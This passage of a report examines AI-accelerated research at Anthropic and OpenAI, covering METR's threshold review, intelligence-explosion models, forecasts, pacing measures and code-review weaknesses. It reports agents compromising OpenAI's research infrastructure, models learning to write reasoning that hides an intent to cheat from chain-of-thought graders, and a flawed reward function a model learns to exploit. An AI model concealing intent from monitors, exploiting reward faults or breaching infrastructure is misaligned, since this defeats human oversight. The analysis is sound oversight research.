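The policy states that this doubling isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. It also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic has to compare its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much. The second comparison is stricter than METR's, which uses the average rate over 19 months. If Anthropic progressed faster than that average for part of the period, a pace 1.9 times the average would be less than 1.9 times its fastest rate.

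Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the report covered an unreleased model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than Mythos.

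A private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. The estimate was so uncertain that the data could hardly distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public statement gave the figure as "less than two". METR thought "about two" would have been more informative. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking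 they hadn't.

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. On 26 October, in a filing for a planned sale of shares to the public, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it amended the filing to add that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

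On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said the model hadn't met it, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

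Counting expectations helps because a company that waits for benchmark results will learn about an acceleration only after it has used the faster research to build new models. But counting them also makes the decision harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't publish.

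For this stage, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Its policy calls this "eyes on everything". The company also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and produce reports that are open to outside review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

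## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Coding agents speed up the research that produces better models, and those models become the next coding agents. Suppose one generation of agents makes a company's research 20% faster. The company finishes its next model sooner, and if that model's agents make research 50% faster, the following model arrives sooner still. But each advance also uses up some of the easier ideas. If the new agents help only enough to make up for that, research stays 20% faster but doesn't keep speeding up.

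Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably contribute to their own development in some way. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the rarer case in which progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added more people or chips. An "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which capabilities would in theory become infinite within a finite time.

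### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A short formula shows what determines whether the speed-up feeds on itself. In it, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By one measure, better methods raised A about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

When A rises, the same chips can do more AI research work, which speeds up progress. The remaining ideas also get harder to find, which slows it down. If computing power is fixed and AI does nearly all the research, then:

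growth rate of A = k × A^(α−β)

Here k is a constant and α is how much AI labour adds to research, as in Cotra's Cobb-Douglas formula. Doubling the labour makes research 2^α times as fast. The exponent β is how fast ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A divides the progress from the same effort by 2^β. Growth speeds up if α is larger than β and fades if it is smaller.

Suppose α is 0.5. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). If β is 0.7, each doubling lowers it by about 13% (a factor of 2^−0.2). Assuming the first doubling takes a year, the table shows how these changes compound over ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times larger. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

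| β | Change in growth rate per doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +15% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | none | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | −13% | 42 months | 20 years |

In the top row, A would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop the growth first. In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still slows, so full automation isn't enough for an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had claimed otherwise in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

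Even if the feedback loop fades, AI could still improve quickly because companies keep adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

The ratio of α to β, often called r, is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles. Growth speeds up when r is above 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. That suggests the growing difficulty of finding new ideas wouldn't be enough on its own to stop an intelligence explosion, although the data are limited. Researchers also had more and more chips during the period studied, so some of the progress credited to their effort may have come from the chips.

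Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They calculated that it would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. From reported uplift among AI engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 at 15%.

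The two results are compatible because r measures what extra research effort achieves, while the 9% also depends on how much effort today's agents can supply. The loop could get stronger as agents take over more of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the return per point had been rising. Their calculation, which they call rough, dates from September 2026, before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. It also relies on self-reported uplift, and such reports have proved too high before.

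Even a loop that is strong enough today could later weaken. Suppose a training program spends half its time on each of two jobs, and AI can speed up only one of them. However fast that job gets, the whole program can never become more than twice as fast. Some jobs also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever is holding it back.

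### Can labour replace experiment compute?

A shortage of chips for experiments could stop the loop, depending on how well labour can replace compute. A researcher with few chips can think harder about which ideas to test, or try them on small models first, but at some point may have to run a large experiment to learn anything more.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this by estimating σ, the measure of substitutability that Kwa applied to code and other work, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company shifts heavily towards chips when they become cheaper relative to researchers, it can probably substitute one for the other, so σ is high.

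Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite results. When compute meant raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes. When it meant the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was about zero. (The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.) A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

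The answers conflict because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Measured by the price of a calculation, computing got cheaper and companies bought more of it, as people do when it can replace something else. Measured by the cost of a large experiment, its price rose faster than wages and companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

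The choice matters because AI that improves only software could plausibly cause an explosion if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, that could happen only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Human researchers would then have been heading for an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data can't settle the matter. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both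 of their estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on large experiments.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that nobody yet knows whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. There is some reason to think agents can do more with the same compute. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests used its experiment compute more effectively than human experts did, although only on fixed, well-defined problems. If agents also get better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large models, a company can test more ideas on the same chips.

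A company can also buy more chips. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and so more experiments. This is a feedback loop too, but its speed depends on how quickly chips can be made and power stations built.

METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent Anthropic from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it rules out a shortage of compute for experiments.

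### Research taste

Agents are weakest at judgements that nobody can check quickly, and a company may need people for those long after agents do everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of tasks in which doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. Better AI gets more work out of each chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If it only got more work out of each chip, the tasks left to people would soon limit research as a whole.

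Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste. Setting the direction of research takes a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who do only that can each direct far more research. But by Amdahl's law, if direction-setting makes up 5% of the work and stays with people, research can become at most 20 times as fast, which would be an enormous change but not runaway acceleration.

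How long taste could delay full automation depends on how fast models learn the parts of it that are hard to test. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum writer ronbodkin (2026) separates two kinds of judgement. The first is judging whether an improvement in a small experiment will carry over to a large model, which a company can check by training the large model. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which may become clear only once people use the model.

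ronbodkin adapted a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI development might unfold. If both kinds of judgement improve at the same rapid rate, AI surpasses top human experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If judgement about real value improves only a sixth as fast, that happens in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, not a measurement. The result is still informative, because even a severe weakness in one important skill delayed the forecast by only 20 months.

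### Training runs and human review

A better training method contributes to the feedback loop only once a model trained with it starts doing research. If training takes three months, the loop can repeat at most four times a year, however fast the agents work. Companies can shorten the wait by giving an existing model more post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. Long training runs may slow the loop without stopping it, because they don't limit how much better each new model is.

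Human review, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, differs from the other limits because a company can decide to remove it. More chips take years to build, and nobody knows how to train good research taste quickly, but managers can decide at any time to let agents merge code that no person has checked.

### Forecasts of automated research

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, current trends level off, perhaps because research taste doesn't improve with scale or because the world can't build chips and power supplies fast enough. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction and judge the results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In mid-2026, Anthropic thought it was probably heading for this future. In the third,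 AI systems build their own successors, and computing power largely determines how fast they improve.

In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with models well behind the best.

METR's assessment in November led several forecasters to expect automation sooner. Cotra expects the estimated tenfold uplift at Anthropic to grow as models improve, so that each new model arrives sooner. Cotra calculated that if this acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

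The argument doesn't depend on a new breakthrough, which is its strength. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace so much in about a year, we would need a reason to expect the rise to end now. One possible reason is Cotra's own point that uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The extrapolation assumes uplift will grow by considerably more than that. It also relies on the tenfold estimate, which is uncertain.

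*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives a more detailed forecast of two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best people at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

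All the forecasters in the group now think that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the one who expected it soonest gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They combined several methods:

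| What the method extends into the future | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in research taste, along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full computer model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

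Some of the simpler methods assume that AI won't speed up research any further, so their dates could be too late. But the methods give similar dates partly because they use much of the same evidence, most of it from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

The group's own record is another reason for caution. In its earlier forecasts, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7x by November 2026, which is how the group interprets METR's result. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. Other forecasters were surprised too. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. These forecasts were too low, but a model that was so wrong three months ago could now overestimate the speed-up.

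In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because of METR's report and partly because AI had improved so quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. Much of AI research also produces a measurable score, so he expects a similar leap there.

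In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to a reader who used AI at work every day and thought it wasn't nearly as good as the forecast of recursive self-improvement implied. Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all office work. These limits don't refute the forecast, because AI could become excellent at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at office work. Whether it would then quickly learn everything else is a separate question.

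Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, which gives one argument for a date that late. The loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, and companies can train that skill on an endless supply of problems with clear scores. Running a hospital or negotiating a contract has no such score, and AI may learn to do it well only from data that companies collect by using AI in those jobs. Algorithms could then improve extremely fast for years while most of the economy changed much more slowly.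 However, much better algorithms might also let AI learn from far less data, which would weaken this argument.

The forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest. Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought that people should prepare in much the same way whether the figure is 20% or 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below half, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also warns that small differences in acceleration can move such dates a long way. Likewise, in the illustrative formula, changing β from 0.3 to 0.7 more than triples the time a thousandfold improvement takes.

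### Attempts to slow the loop

OpenAI restricted its own research in the summer of 2026 after agents compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, for two weeks. On 7 August, it limited work on its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

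In the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using almost three times as much as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

The restrictions limited work on the riskiest model, as intended, but they hardly reduced the amount of research computing because researchers found other uses for the chips. Those uses may have been less valuable, since researchers had presumably preferred to work on Astra. The figures cover only one week and one type of training, so they don't show whether the pattern lasted.

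Anthropic's chief executive has proposed slowing this feedback loop. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested laws that would, among other things, make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

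As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During the wait, Anthropic has promised not to use the model for research aimed at making future AI more capable, though it could still do safety research with it. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

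Two groups of forecasters have modelled the effect of these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long they would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
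|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during those six weeks and use what they find when training starts.

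A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to each new model, so the lost time adds up. Its effect is still limited because, as during a longer training run, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock based theirs on the AI Futures Project's model. Both assume that a company follows the rule throughout a period of very fast progress, but Anthropic has called its wait an experiment.

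These delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risks. Häggström, who wants companies to stop, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Lifland considers the wait useful practice, but would prefer an immediate pause in AI R&D and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead. An agreement would be hard to enforce because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

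Lifland also favours limiting the total computing power that companies may use for AI R&D. OpenAI's experience in August supports this approach, because a limit on the total would have prevented researchers from moving their work to other models.

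## How code is reviewed, and why errors get through

At the leading AI companies, automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human engineer normally check an agent's code before the company puts it into use. These checks catch different kinds of error, and some errors get past all of them. The volume of code has also grown much faster than the number of people who can read it.

### One change, from tests to training run

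Suppose a company trains a model on mathematics problems. A program called a reward function compares each of the model's answers with a stored correct answer and awards a point if they match. The program is slow, so a researcher asks an agent to speed it up. The agent's version is ten times as fast, but it wrongly awards points for some blank answers. Some problems, mostly ones that ask for a proof, have no stored answer. If the model also leaves its answer blank, the new version treats the two blanks as a match.

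Automated tests come first. They run the code on examples with known results, so they are good at catching crashes and changes that break something that used to work. But they cover only the cases someone thought of. If every problem in the tests has a stored answer, code that fails when the answer is missing will still pass. If the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, it probably overlooked the same case in both.

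The AI reviewer can read every line of every change without getting tired. It might notice that the new version doesn't handle missing answers, but mention this only as a minor remark, because it may not have seen the training data that determines whether the problem matters. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when it listed fatal faults among many small ones.

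A human engineer may know that the data includes proof problems, and so is the most likely to ask what happens to them. But the engineer sees passing tests, a favourable AI review and several hundred lines of unfamiliar code, with more changes waiting for review.

Merging can also introduce errors, because two changes that are each correct may not work together. For example, another team might have written a program that fills in missing answers with blanks. Rerunning the tests on the combined code catches these conflicts only in the cases the tests cover.

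The last chance to catch a fault is when the company first uses the code. Some faults are obvious at that point, like the upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs. With the faulty reward function, the training run finishes and the average reward goes up, but the model gradually learns to leave proof problems blank. If the company's benchmark contains only problems with numerical answers, the model's score may look normal.

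### Eight times as much code to check

An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need an eight-hour day to review eight times as much at the same pace. A company can let code wait, have people read it faster, or give part of the job to AI. Anthropic has done at least the last of these and still reports that human review is a bottleneck.

In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, before they reached production. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real improvement, but it isn't nearly enough to offset the growth in code.

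Suppose a group of engineers let 30 bugs a month into production in 2024. With eight times as much code and the same number of escaped bugs per line, they would let in 240 a month. If an AI reviewer caught a third of those, 160 would remain, about 5.3 times as many as in 2024.

This calculation assumes that a line of code is as likely to contain a bug as before, and that people still catch the same share of bugs although they have much more to read. It also assumes that the AI reviewer does as well on all escaped bugs as it did on those behind past incidents, and that the number of engineers stays the same. The result changes a lot if one of the first three assumptions is wrong, or if the extra lines are mostly padding:

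| Assumption changed | Escaped bugs compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 times |
| New code has half as many bugs per line | 2.7 times |
| The AI reviewer catches two thirds of escaped bugs | 2.7 times |
| Agents use 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, and the extra lines add no bugs | 2.9 times |
| Overloaded human reviewers let 50% more bugs through | 8 times |

To get back to the 2024 number, the company would need to cut the remaining rate of escaped bugs by about 81%. In May 2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was roughly as good as human code, which suggests a similar bug rate, not one four fifths lower. Models have improved since then. Agents can also fix bugs faster than people, so five times as many bugs wouldn't necessarily do five times as much damage.

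The test on past incidents also covers only bugs that caused visible trouble on a public website, whereas a fault in research code may go unnoticed and never cause an incident. Nor does the one-third figure account for false alarms. If the reviewer raised ten false alarms for every real bug, the engineers in the example would have to sort through 800 false alarms each month to find 80 bugs.

Some evidence points to the same strain outside the AI companies. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have sped up writing code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for finding the causes of bugs and so has an interest in that result. But the result is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer.

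### Why people check less

People tend to watch a machine less closely the more reliable it seems, which psychologists call automation complacency. This is partly sensible, since checking takes time and a reliable machine needs less of it. But it can cause trouble when the amount of work grows faster than the machine's reliability.

Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a week, of which 20 were faulty. Agents now produce 800 changes a week, of which 5% are faulty. The number of faulty changes has doubled to 40 a week, but careful reading seems much less worthwhile because a reviewer now finds something wrong with one change in twenty instead of one in five.

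In Anthropic's August 2025 survey and interviews, many staff said they started with simple tasks and handed over harder ones as their trust grew. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now even for the daily commute, trusting that it had "considered all options". The company's usage logs are consistent with this. Between February and August 2025, the average difficulty of Claude Code tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, while people sent fewer messages per session. Better models may explain some of that drop, since they need less guidance.

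Claude Code's wider user base shows a similar trend. By default, the program asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can turn on automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of the requests they see. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, which rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions. According to The Decoder, experienced users don't step in much more often to make up for it.

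Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that some users may be changing a default setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Approving 93% of requests isn't necessarily careless either, since that share of them may be harmless.

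Approving an agent's actions is also different from approving its code. An engineer might let an agent work undisturbed for an hour and then read every line it wrote. These figures show that people supervise agents less closely while the agents are working, which is only indirect evidence of how carefully people review the code afterward.

Even people who want to check code carefully may become less able to. Anthropic's survey describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. Some engineers deliberately solve problems without AI to stay in practice. Others use Claude for work they couldn't do themselves. One backend engineer, for example, used it to build a complex user interface. An engineer in that position can see whether the interface works but may not be able to tell whether the code is sound. A security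 engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said only an experienced person would have recognised the problem.

Colleagues may also catch fewer mistakes by chance. One Anthropic employee said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. At OpenAI, researchers post less in one of the main internal channels for technical help. This saves time, but a colleague who helps with a broken experiment sometimes notices another problem with it.

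### Research code that runs but is wrong

A bug in a shopping website usually annoys a user, who reports it. Research code often has no such user. Its output is a number or graph that nobody knew in advance, so a wrong result can look as believable as a right one.

A data filter can cause the same problem as the reward function in the earlier example. Suppose an agent writes a filter to remove low-quality text from the training data, but the filter also removes most short answers. The model trained on this data turns out slightly worse, and the researchers conclude that filtering doesn't help. They can't tell from the experiment that the idea was good and the code was faulty.

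Faulty tests of a finished model can be worse because they often give welcome results. If some of the test questions were also in the training data, the model can remember the answers and its score will be too high. Researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, so errors that make a model look better are more likely to go unnoticed. If a safety test misses dangerous behaviour, the company may believe that the model is safe.

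Agents don't reliably notice such problems themselves. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes OpenAI case studies in which agents worked quickly on clearly specified tasks but couldn't reliably judge whether the science was right. The researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report also complained of bad code and faulty analysis. Analysis is especially hard to review because every line of a program can work as intended even when the analysis addresses the wrong question.

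Success in open-ended AI research is "often not immediately clear or verifiable", according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A researcher may need weeks of further work to find out that an early result was wrong, and by then other experiments may depend on it. Vivek Natarajan, who leads work on one of Google DeepMind's research agents, says in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the company's article about AI agents in science, that one made-up claim on page 10 "can invalidate the whole thing".

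Research code may also get the least review. One engineer in Anthropic's survey said that "throwaway" debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". This is reasonable if a bug only means rerunning the script, but people may keep using the result after they discard the script. For example, a 50-line program that compares two training methods can determine which one the company uses for its next model, even though the program never enters the shared codebase and nobody reviews it.

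### When one model writes and reviews

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. Claude models are trained on much of the same data with similar methods, so they may share misconceptions. If one model writes code based on a wrong assumption about how a software library works, the model reviewing it may share that assumption and approve the code.

The problem is worse because agents usually test and correct their own work before they submit it. In an invented example, an agent's first draft contains 60 careless slips and 40 misunderstandings. The agent finds 50 of the slips, leaving 10 slips and 40 misunderstandings. A reviewer with the same misconceptions might find 8 of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, or 16% of the remaining errors. A reviewer that shared only half of the misconceptions could find up to 28 errors, or 56%. This is why a reviewer is most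 useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code.

This is another reason to be cautious about Anthropic's one-third result. Anthropic describes the bugs in that test as mistakes its engineers missed in code they wrote, so Claude was largely checking human work. Claude could do worse on code it wrote itself, which now makes up most of the total.

A reviewer from the same model family can still be useful. It starts without the writer's earlier reasoning, so that reasoning doesn't bias it toward the writer's approach. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewing copy of the model found many of the same faults as the human experts. A company could also use a rival's model as a second reviewer, but it would have to show its competitor some of its most valuable code. An open-weight model, which a company can run on its own computers, avoids that problem but may be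 a weaker reviewer.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had a quiet fault of this kind in their training systems. It involved the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read this text partly to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't.

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's attempts is often another language model, which reads a record of each attempt. If the grader can read the model's chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a higher score. For example, a model that loses points for writing that it intends to cheat might stop writing this but still cheat. OpenAI had shown in earlier research that this can happen, and had a policy against grading the chain of thought of its reasoning models.

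In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during some training runs it had accidentally given graders access to the reasoning of models it later released: GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The fault affected several generations of models before a new automated system found it.

Such a fault could easily escape notice. A program has to remove the reasoning from each record before the record reaches the grader. If someone adds a new type of training task and its records skip that step, nothing crashes, the grader still returns a score, and the model still improves. This is only one possible explanation of what went wrong, but it shows how engineers could break a rule they all know without any line of code looking wrong.

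OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and its evidence suggested that it hadn't. It also asked for an outside opinion, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. The damage was therefore probably small, but OpenAI learned this only after it had released the models.

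Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* uses Anthropic's own reports to show that the company made a similar mistake more than once. In one case, the code that calculated rewards could read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research noted that Anthropic wasn't relying much on readable reasoning in its safety case at the time, and thought the company took more care with measures more central to its plans. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's priorities, but a company can't easily undo the training if it later wants to rely on its models' reasoning.

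Before OpenAI's disclosure, the same article praised the company for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding this mistake, because its models appeared quite willing to write down their intention to misbehave. The praise and the evidence for it weren't unreasonable, but the models' behavior wasn't enough to show how OpenAI had trained them.

It is unclear whether people or agents wrote the faulty code at either company. Either way, the cases show that this kind of error can last for months in systems run by expert teams. Agents would make such errors more common if they changed training code more often and people understood less of it.

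### Remedies and their costs

More AI review is the easiest remedy, since a company can have several models read every change for much less than it would pay an engineer. But people still have to deal with what the models find. When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search important software for security flaws, the model found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks, and fixing the flaws became slower than finding them. Agents can write many of the fixes, but someone has to review those too.

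OpenAI found its grading error with an automated system. Companies can build such checks to watch the running program as well as read its code. For the grading error, a simple check could search everything the grader receives for text from the model's reasoning and raise an alarm if it finds any. It would work no matter what caused the fault or who wrote the code. But someone has to decide in advance what to look for, and this check wouldn't notice the blank proofs in the earlier example.

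Repeating an experiment independently can catch errors nobody anticipated. Running the same code again helps expose lucky results, such as those the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval got by repeating nearly identical training runs. But a bug will produce the same wrong answer every time. To catch it, a second person or agent has to write new code from a description of the experiment, without seeing the original. If the two versions give different results, at least one is wrong.

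In one of OpenAI's case studies, agents produced HelixForge, a faster version of the established genetics program BamSurgeon. In a test on part of one donor's genome, HelixForge ran 59.6 times faster, and its average error in one important measure fell from 0.076 to 0.034. Researchers could measure these improvements because they had an older program and known values to compare it with. A new training method has neither, so a company would have to create and run the second version itself. That roughly doubles the computing an experiment needs, which is practical for small tests but not for the largest training runs.

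Machine-checked proofs offer much stronger guarantees for some code. A programmer or an AI states exactly what a program must do and writes a mathematical proof that it always does so. A simple, well-tested proof checker then verifies each step. The checker isn't a language model, so it doesn't share the writer's misconceptions. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found in them.

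These proofs cover narrow properties. One shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but not that the programs do anything useful. The same limit applies to AI research. An engineer could prove that a reward function never gives points for a blank answer, but only after thinking of that case. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that a reward function encourages good reasoning or that a benchmark measures what researchers care about.

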